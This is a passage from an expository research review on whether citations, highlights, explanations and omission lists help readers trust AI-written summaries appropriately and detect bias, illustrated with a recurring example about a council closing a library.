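Two-sided arguments would suit the library summary. A note on the savings claim could give both the council leader's figure of £400,000 and an independent audit's figure of £150,000. Unlike a citation of S2, the note would tell readers about the audit even if they didn't open any sources. But someone would first have to make sure that the model found the right counterargument.

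The other study concerns answers from retrieval-augmented generation. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant documents and covered the topic well. The other came from the model's memory or covered only one aspect of the topic. The workers then saw the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation:

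- the passages that supported the answer
- links from each statement to its supporting passage
- a note on whether the answer covered several aspects of the topic or missed important ones

Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Links for each statement changed the most choices from the worse answer to the better one (27), followed by lists of passages (23) and notes on coverage (19). However, each kind of explanation appeared with different questions, so these numbers are not a fair ranking.

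The explanations made the choice fairly easy because they openly described the weaker answer's faults, for example that it had "no traceable origin" or might miss important points. Real systems rarely label their own output this way, and they would first need a reliable way to detect the problem. The improvement shows that people often take notice of an accurate warning. Workers also saw each pair twice in a row, so the new information may have seemed like a hint to change their minds. Six of the 21 workers did all five sets of questions and so made 60 per cent of the comparisons.

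Readers' comments help explain why so many preferred the weaker answers. Some liked an answer because it was clearer or gave practical examples. Others cared about sources for factual questions but dismissed them for matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film. Adding links to every summary may therefore affect readers differently depending on the topic.

The notes on coverage are unusual because they identify omissions, which citations can't reveal. For the library summary, such a note might list the audit and the petition as missing. The notes changed 19 choices in 100 comparisons, which is a modest but promising result.

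### Highlights for checking legal summaries

*Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to real summarisation work. It studied only two legal editors at Thomson Reuters, who checked and corrected machine-written summaries of the allegations in court cases averaging about 15 pages. The Thomson Reuters model was a pointer-generator network, an older kind of summariser than today's LLMs, trained on 800,000 cases with summaries by editors.

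The researchers highlighted the court documents in two ways. One method shaded words according to the model's attention weights, averaged over the whole summary, with darker blue for higher weights. The other did not use the model and highlighted, in a single shade, source sentences that shared pairs of neighbouring words with the summary.

| Comparison | Median time without highlights | Median time with highlights |
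|---|---|---|
| Attention highlights (first round) | 148 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Text-overlap highlights (second round) | 120 seconds | 118 seconds |

Each figure covers 22 cases. The editors worked much faster with attention highlights, but overlap highlights made no significant difference to their speed. The second round took place three weeks later with different cases, and the editors were faster in that round even without highlights. Each kind of highlight should therefore be compared with the unhighlighted cases from its own round.

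The editors' comments suggest a practical reason for the difference. Overlap highlights mostly led them to text whose content was already in the summary. Attention highlights also marked other relevant passages in lighter blue, which the editors used to add missing details. One summary wrongly described an insurance dispute as a car accident, and the highlighted text helped an editor notice and correct the mistake. Text overlap would also be unhelpful for the library summary, because S4 shares few words with it. Attention might highlight the audit even though the model left it out of the summary.

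Norkute and colleagues suggest that attention highlights worked better partly because they were closer to the model's own decision-making. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two kinds of highlight also differed in shading and in how much text they covered, and the researchers did not delete highlighted passages to see whether the summary changed. The ContextCite experiments showed that averaged attention can be a poor guide to influence.

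It is also unclear whether the faster reviews were as good, because the researchers did not check how many errors remained in the edited summaries. Part of the time saved could have come from less careful reading. The model received only about the first 4,800 words of each document, but one editor said of the attention highlights that the system "did look at whole case", and trusted it more for that reason. Editors reviewing a longer case could take the absence of highlights near the end to mean that nothing there was important, when the model had not processed that part.

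### Why coloured text raised trust in one study and lowered it in another

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) asked 104 employees of a technology company to compare ways of marking an AI answer about Beyoncé's films. The researchers wrote the answer themselves and made about half of it wrong. It appeared beside a Wikipedia paragraph with the correct facts, which participants knew they could rely on.

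Some designs coloured the answer from red to green according to how well the paragraph supported each part. Others linked the answer to the paragraph with reference numbers, or highlighted the parts of the paragraph that the answer had supposedly used. Participants rated their trust in the AI system and how easily they could check the answer, both out of 7. The table leaves out two designs that also showed numerical scores.

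| Marking | Trust in the system | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Colour on every phrase | 3.31 | 4.74 |
| Colour on doubtful phrases only | 3.22 | 4.53 |
| Colour on every word | 3.62 | 4.72 |
| Colour on doubtful words only | 3.49 | 4.88 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlights in the source paragraph | 3.23 | 3.81 |

All the markings raised trust in the system, even though half of its answer was wrong. Participants said that reference numbers and source highlights made the answer harder to check, and some found the markings distracting. The order may have affected the ratings, because everyone saw the unmarked version first and the source markings last.

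The effect of colour on trust depended on how accurate people had thought the unmarked answer was. The 87 people who had rated its accuracy at 4 or below trusted the system more after seeing the colours. The 17 who had rated it higher, and so had apparently missed the errors, trusted it less. Do and colleagues see this as evidence that the colours helped people adjust their trust appropriately. Some of the change might have happened anyway, because people who give unusually high or low ratings often give more moderate ones the next time.

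In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, highlighting lowered trust. They used green for statements that web pages supported and orange for statements that web pages disputed or did not mention. Trust fell by a further 0.34 points when people saw only orange highlights instead of both colours.

The results probably differ partly because participants in the two studies were judging different things. Do and colleagues asked about the system, and there is some reason to think better of a system that marks its own mistakes. Li and Aral asked about the response, and a warning that other pages dispute a statement is a good reason to trust that statement less.

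The readers in the two studies also started with different information. Most of the participants who read about Beyoncé could see from the paragraph that the answer was bad, so the colours confirmed what they knew. Li and Aral's participants had no source text beside the answer, so they often learned something new from an orange highlight. They were like the 17 people who had missed the errors, whose trust also fell. This explanation fits both studies, but nobody has tested it by showing the same highlights to readers with and without the source.

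Neither study measured whether readers trust accurate responses more than inaccurate ones. Do and colleagues used a single answer, and Li and Aral did not compare trust in the two kinds of response. Li and Aral's result would be an improvement if highlights lower trust mainly in false statements, but if they lower trust in everything, readers may start to reject good summaries as well.

### Whether faithfulness itself makes a difference to readers

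None of these experiments varied the faithfulness of an explanation while keeping everything else the same. The experiments by Ding et al. and by Li and Aral varied whether links were relevant or valid, and those by Kim et al. and by Palod et al. varied whether answers were correct. Łajewska and Balog varied the quality of the answers, and all their explanations described that quality truthfully.

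Some readers take a citation as a claim about where information came from. One participant in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues said that a citation implied that the information "came from this source". In their main experiment, however, ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers and a different system, Perplexity, supplied the links. The sources improved people's decisions even though ChatGPT had not used them, because the content of the pages was helpful.

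Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the full reasoning traces. DeepSeek R1 generated the traces before answering, while a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. A trace may be unfaithful, but there is even less reason to expect another model's justification to describe how R1 reached its answer. Participants seem to have rated clarity, which is part of plausibility.

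Palod and colleagues also cite a more directly relevant 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues. According to Palod and colleagues, people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. One would expect this result if readers cannot tell the difference.

A stricter experiment could use the version of the library article in which both S2 and S6 give the leader's figure of £400,000. Suppose changing the figure in S6 changes the summary, but changing it in S2 does not. The experimenter could show half the readers a citation of S6, which is faithful, and the other half a citation of S2, which is not. Both sentences support the claim equally well, so the two groups should trust the summary about the same amount. The groups might differ if asked, "If the newspaper corrected the figure in S6, would the summary change?" Readers with the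 faithful citation would have better grounds for answering yes.

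## Whether keywords and sources help readers detect bias in a summary

A summary can be one-sided even if every statement in it is true and every citation is correct. Consider two summaries of the library article:

- "The council voted to close the Elm Street library [S1], which its leader said saves £400,000 a year [S2]. It closes in March [S5]."
- "The council voted to close the Elm Street library [S1]. Opponents brought a petition with 3,000 names [S3], and an independent audit put the saving at £150,000 [S4]."

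The council's press office could have written the first summary, and the campaign to save the library could have written the second. Both should get perfect scores for citation recall and precision, even though the first omits the petition and the audit and the second omits the leader's estimate.

Keywords drawn from a summary can't reveal such gaps either. "Close", "saves" and "March" describe the first summary well, but no list made from its words could include "petition" or "audit".

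### Where the slant comes from

Sometimes the documents are already slanted. If the newspaper had never mentioned the audit, an accurate summary would omit it too, and a link to the article wouldn't reveal the omission. The model can also add slant by leaving out information, as in both summaries above, or through its wording, for example by writing that the council "axed" the library or by presenting the leader's estimate as a fact.

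Citations are most useful against slanted wording, because a reader can compare "axed" in the summary with "voted to close" in S1. They help somewhat with slant inherited from a source if they name the outlet and the reader knows its leanings. They help with omission only if the reader reads beyond the cited sentence. Asking for a second summary may not help, since models tend to select nearly the same content each time.

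### How researchers measure it

Changing only the politician's name in an article shows whether a model treats the same facts differently. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, took 157,648 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each name with the other man's, Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's, and compared the summaries from before and after the change.

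Zhou and Tan tested four summarisers that predate today's LLMs. The three that wrote their own sentences named Trump less often than the other presidents in otherwise identical articles. These three also tended to call Biden "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. They were trained to summarise on news from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time, so the error may come from outdated information rather than a political preference. Zhou and Tan reject the label "anti-Trump" for their results.

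Another method compares a model's ordinary summaries with deliberately partisan ones. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They asked LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and PaLM 2 for three summaries of each article: a default one, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. They then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set:

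polarization index = accuracy (Democratic vs default) − accuracy (Republican vs default)

If a classifier recognised 60 per cent of the pro-Democratic summaries and 69 per cent of the pro-Republican ones, the index would be −9 points, meaning that the default summaries were harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones than from the Republican ones. The models generally leaned this way, by as much as 9.49 points on guns and 6.14 on healthcare.

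The models are old, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. The index would have a weakness even with newer models, because it doesn't use the original article. If most of the articles leaned left, even summaries that followed them exactly would look closer to the Democratic versions. The index would also be negative if a model exaggerated more when writing for Republicans.

Counting who gets into a summary is a more direct way to measure omission. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. Their procedure had three steps:

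1. A model summarises the whole debate.
2. A different model extracts everything that the summary attributes to each speaker.
3. A program compares this with what the speaker originally said.

The comparison gives low recall if the summary leaves out much of a speech, and low precision if it attributes things to the speaker that the speech doesn't support. An invented debate about doughnuts shows why comparing speaker by speaker matters. When the researchers compared whole texts, a summary that ignored one of the three speakers scored higher (0.71) than a fair paraphrase (0.62). When they compared speaker by speaker, the paraphrase scored higher (0.56) than the incomplete summary (0.51).

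A speaker's position in the debate had a large effect on the summaries. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small models, ignored many of the speakers in the middle altogether. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers, while GPT-5 showed much less of this bias. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results helped, but telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't.

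The Claude models also included more of what speakers from left-of-centre parties had said, and so did Phi-4 once the researchers had reduced the effect of speaking order. The gap was mainly in recall. The summaries left out more of what other speakers had said but did not misquote them more, so checking citations would not have revealed the gap.

### Why AI browsers seemed to reduce bias

The most recent large study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), reached a more reassuring result. The researchers collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and had Chrome, Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise each one. An LLM rated every article and summary for its attitude to the two main parties and for its political slant, which it judged from framing, tone and evaluative language.

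| Article | Number of articles | Share of summaries that were more neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 28.3% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

Of the 8,381 articles without an ideological slant, 94.7 per cent had neutral summaries. An average browser made about 1,650 slanted articles more neutral and added a slant to about 440 neutral ones. The browsers therefore reduced bias overall, although roughly 70 per cent of the slanted articles did not get a more neutral summary. Some of the reduction could come from length, since a short text has less room for loaded phrases.

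These results partly agree with the older ones. The browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats, and criticism of Republicans less often than criticism of Democrats, which matches the direction of the lean that Vijay and colleagues reported. Xia and colleagues think this pattern may only reflect how the original articles expressed their views. Edge toned down 53 per cent of right-leaning articles and 34 per cent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

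Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study measured.

| Study | What the measure can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Tan | Different treatment of the same facts because of a name | Slant that doesn't depend on who is named |
| Vijay and colleagues | A lean in the finished summary | Whether the model added the lean or the article already had it |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Missing or misrepresented speakers | Loaded wording |
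| Xia and colleagues | Changes in tone and framing | Omissions that leave the tone neutral |

Both library summaries at the start of this section would probably count as neutral in the browser study, because neither uses loaded language. A model could tone down the wording of every article and still leave out more from one side than the other, so the browser results and the parliamentary results can both be right.

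The tasks also differ, since a model summarising a debate has to choose among dozens of speakers, while a model summarising one article can follow the journalist's selection. Newer models may also be more even-handed than those of 2023 and 2024, but these studies can't show this because none applied the same measure to both generations. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It compared "neutral" summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. Summaries that closely resembled both sides' coverage tended to be nearer the right's, while those that moderately resembled both tended to be nearer the left's.

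### Preferences for certain sources

When documents disagree, a model may choose between them partly by who published them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open models with invented people, places and organisations, so that the models couldn't know the right answer. Each question came with two tables that gave different values for one fact, such as a person's nationality. The researchers measured how the probability of an answer changed when they named the sources:

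source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources. If the probability rises to 0.65 when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 0.15. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

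These were multiple-choice questions, whereas a summary can report both values. But the library article contains this kind of conflict, between the council leader's £400,000 and the audit's £150,000, and the six-sentence version repeats the leader's figure. If the results carry over to summaries, that repetition could bias a summary towards the leader's figure, and a citation of S2 would not show this.

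The names of real outlets have a similar effect on which articles a model selects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlet. The models had to choose one article and explain why. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed the choices. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would choose a right-leaning story if it carried one of those outlets' names.

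Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for certain sources, and sometimes strengthened it. Asking them which outlets they preferred was also unreliable, because their answers often differed from the rankings implied by their choices.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found comparable behaviour in 12 search agents that chose things like products, hotels and research papers. When the better item came from a source the agent disliked, the agent chose an item from a preferred source about two thirds of the time, even though that item met one fewer of the user's requirements. Hiding the source, supplying missing information about the items, and using a prompt that countered the agent's specific preconceptions each weakened the preference. Such a prompt may work better than a general instruction to be unbiased.

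A list of citations shows which outlets the system used, but not whether it passed over an equally good article because of the outlet's name. A tester could check for this by removing the outlets' names, generating the summary again and comparing which facts appear.

### Teaching readers to spot biased words

In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual indicators help readers notice loaded language. They randomly assigned 214 people in the United States to one of six indicators or to a control group with none. Everyone first read nine short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with their group's indicator or, in the control group, without one. They then all read six statements about abortion without any indicator and clicked on the words they considered biased.

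Three researchers had already marked the biased words. The table shows two measures of how well participants did in the second part. F1 is 1 if a reader marks exactly the same words as the researchers, and d′ is 0 if a reader can't tell biased words from unbiased ones.

| Shown with the first nine statements | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.427 | 0.957 |
| Highlights on biased words | 0.510 | 1.276 |
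| A gauge marked low, medium and high bias | 0.526 | 1.203 |
| A bar showing the share of biased words | 0.430 | 0.941 |
| The outlet's political leaning | 0.446 | 1.001 |
| The share of positive and negative language | 0.474 | 1.077 |
| A trust score | 0.488 | 1.168 |

The control group found 25 per cent of the biased words, compared with 38 per cent for people who had seen the gauge and 37 per cent for those who had seen highlights. Only the highlights clearly improved d′, a measure of how well people tell biased words from unbiased ones, so the gauge may mainly have led people to mark more words. The evidence is fairly weak, because each group had about 30 people and the gains in F1 had p-values of 0.031 and 0.040 in a study with six indicators.

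People were worse at finding biased words in statements that matched their own political views. This match was the strongest predictor of poor detection and mattered more than any indicator. The bar made people perceive less bias than the control group did, perhaps because a partly filled bar without a scale looks reassuring.

The highlights helped because they marked words that experts considered biased. Keywords beside a summary mark words that supposedly mattered, so highlighting "close" and "saves" wouldn't teach anyone to recognise loaded language. A product could highlight biased words in a summary instead, but it would need an automatic detector. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) notes that researchers have judged such detectors' explanations almost entirely on plausibility.

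Better word detection may also help little when the summary's tone is neutral. In the experiment by Hinterreiter and colleagues, the more emotional people found a statement, the more biased they thought it was (a correlation of 0.71). AI browsers tone down anger in more than half of the articles that express it, so a calm summary of a one-sided article could lack the emotion that would have made a reader suspicious. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) concludes from two experiments that perceived bias depends mainly on the ideological frame of an argument, which also suggests looking beyond single words.

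### When a model explains the slant

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations instead of visual cues. Its 124 participants each saw three news extracts, for 372 judgements in total. They classified each extract as left, centre or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation of either one sentence or three points, and answered again.

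The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each outlet. An outlet's rating may not fit every article it publishes, but two trained annotators agreed with the ratings on 90.0 and 81.7 per cent of the extracts.

| GPT-4o's label | Readers who matched the reference before | Readers who matched it after | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
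| Matched the reference | 68% | 76% | 0.46 |
| Differed from the reference | 26% | 18% | 0.45 |

Readers agreed with the reference 47 per cent of the time both before and after seeing GPT-4o's explanations, but they were more confident afterwards. GPT-4o matched the reference about half the time, so the gains and losses in readers' agreement cancelled out.

Longer explanations were more persuasive. People changed 19.9 per cent of their answers after the three-point explanations and 7.5 per cent after the single sentences. However, no group saw a label without an explanation, so the label may have caused some of the changes. No group reread the extract without help either, and practice alone can have an effect. In *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024), a control group that saw no bias labels also became better at detecting bias.

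In *Plausibility Machines* (Wessel, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026), 504 American adults rated the bias of a news article twice. Between ratings, they read an explanation by an LLM or by a person, without knowing which, while a control group read none. Only the LLM's explanations significantly raised the amount of bias people perceived. They also led people to see bias in articles that had little or none, while the human explanations were more accurate overall. The researchers warn that an LLM prompted to identify bias will find some no matter how little there is.

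These findings probably apply to summaries better than the findings on biased words do. The extracts in the study by Wang and colleagues averaged 77 words, about the length of a short summary, and a model can write a convincing note about a summary as easily as about an extract. A note that called the first library summary "balanced and factual" might reassure readers for the wrong reason. Short texts also seem harder to judge. GPT-4o matched the reference labels for 62 per cent of full articles but only about 42 per cent of extracts, though the extracts came from different articles.

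### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown readers the keywords or sources behind a generated summary and measured whether the readers could detect its bias. *Traceable Text* (2024) has a similar design, linking phrases in an AI summary to the matching passages in the source, but its stated aim is to help readers notice hallucinations. Li and Aral collected bias ratings but averaged them into their trust score, and they did not measure how biased each text actually was.

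A direct test could use pairs of summaries like the two about the library, plus a balanced one that includes both the saving and the audit. Some readers would see the summaries alone, while others would also see keywords, citations or a list of omitted facts. All would say whether each summary left out anything that would change their view of the decision. The useful measure would be how much more often readers flag the one-sided summaries than the balanced one.

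Citations might help readers notice omissions by leading some of them to the article, but most people in the experiments on trust rarely opened a source.

### Showing what the summary left out

An omission is hard to check because it leaves "no output span to inspect", as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Their method replaces one fact in the source with several alternatives and measures how much the probability of the existing summary changes. For the library article, a tester might change the audit's £150,000 to £130,000 and then to £170,000. A summary that quotes the audit should become much less likely, while one that ignores it should be less affected. They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, and they caution that its score is a sign that the summary depends on a fact, not the probability that the summary covers it.

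This method needs someone to choose which facts to test. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, makes that choice automatically. It estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record in a summary, then lists the important sentences that are missing:

omissions = the K most important source sentences that the summary does not cover

Suppose such a system ranked the library sentences in the order S1, S4, S2, S3, S5, and K was 4. The first summary covers S1, S2 and S5, so the system would list the audit (S4) and the petition (S3). If K were 2, it would list only the audit.

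The results depend heavily on the ranking, which *OmitEHR* learns from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. That is reasonable where professionals broadly agree on what matters, but a news version trained on one newspaper's summaries would learn that newspaper's priorities, including what it tends to overlook. A simpler option would be to draw keywords from the article without using the summary, and mark the ones that the summary omits. These might well include "audit" and "petition".

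*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that readers benefit from seeing source material that a summary did not use. The researchers gave 18 people summaries of 60-document collections and ten questions about each. Every summary linked each claim to its evidence, and only the arrangement of the documents varied.

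| Arrangement of the documents | Score out of 10 | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| A plain list | 6.33 | 12.25 |
| A map grouping similar documents | 8.61 | 10.68 |
| A map arranged by the parts of the summary | 8.61 | 8.24 |

The plain list shows sources the way products such as NotebookLM usually do. Every version had the same evidence links, so the links alone weren't enough to give people a good picture of the collection. On a map that groups similar documents, an unused topic appears as a cluster far from any sentence of the summary. In one demonstration, a summary of business and science news had almost nothing near a cluster of 26 science articles.

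The largest gains were on questions about the documents themselves, such as which topics they covered. One question closer to bias asked whether the summary discussed one topic more than others. Accuracy on it was 28 percentage points higher with the map of similar documents than with the list, a difference of five people out of 18, but the overall comparison of the three arrangements wasn't significant. Each collection also combined two very different subjects, such as crime and sport, and a missing subject is much easier to notice than a missing argument about the same subject.

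A display could instead show coverage by viewpoint. For the first library summary, it might show that the summary includes the one sentence supporting the closure and neither of the two against it. The speaker-by-speaker method of Cunningham and colleagues could supply such figures for a debate, but nobody seems to have tested them with readers. In the experiment by Hinterreiter and colleagues, simply labelling an outlet's political leaning had no significant effect on how well people found biased words, but this is weak evidence about whether people would notice a missing viewpoint.

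Someone also has to decide what counts as a viewpoint. The audit weakens the case for closing the library, but labelling it as opposition would misrepresent an independent source. If a model assigned the viewpoint labels, readers might accept its mistakes as readily as they accepted GPT-4o's. A list of omitted facts avoids that problem and tells readers more. For example, "An independent audit put the saving at £150,000" is more useful than a count of opposing sentences.
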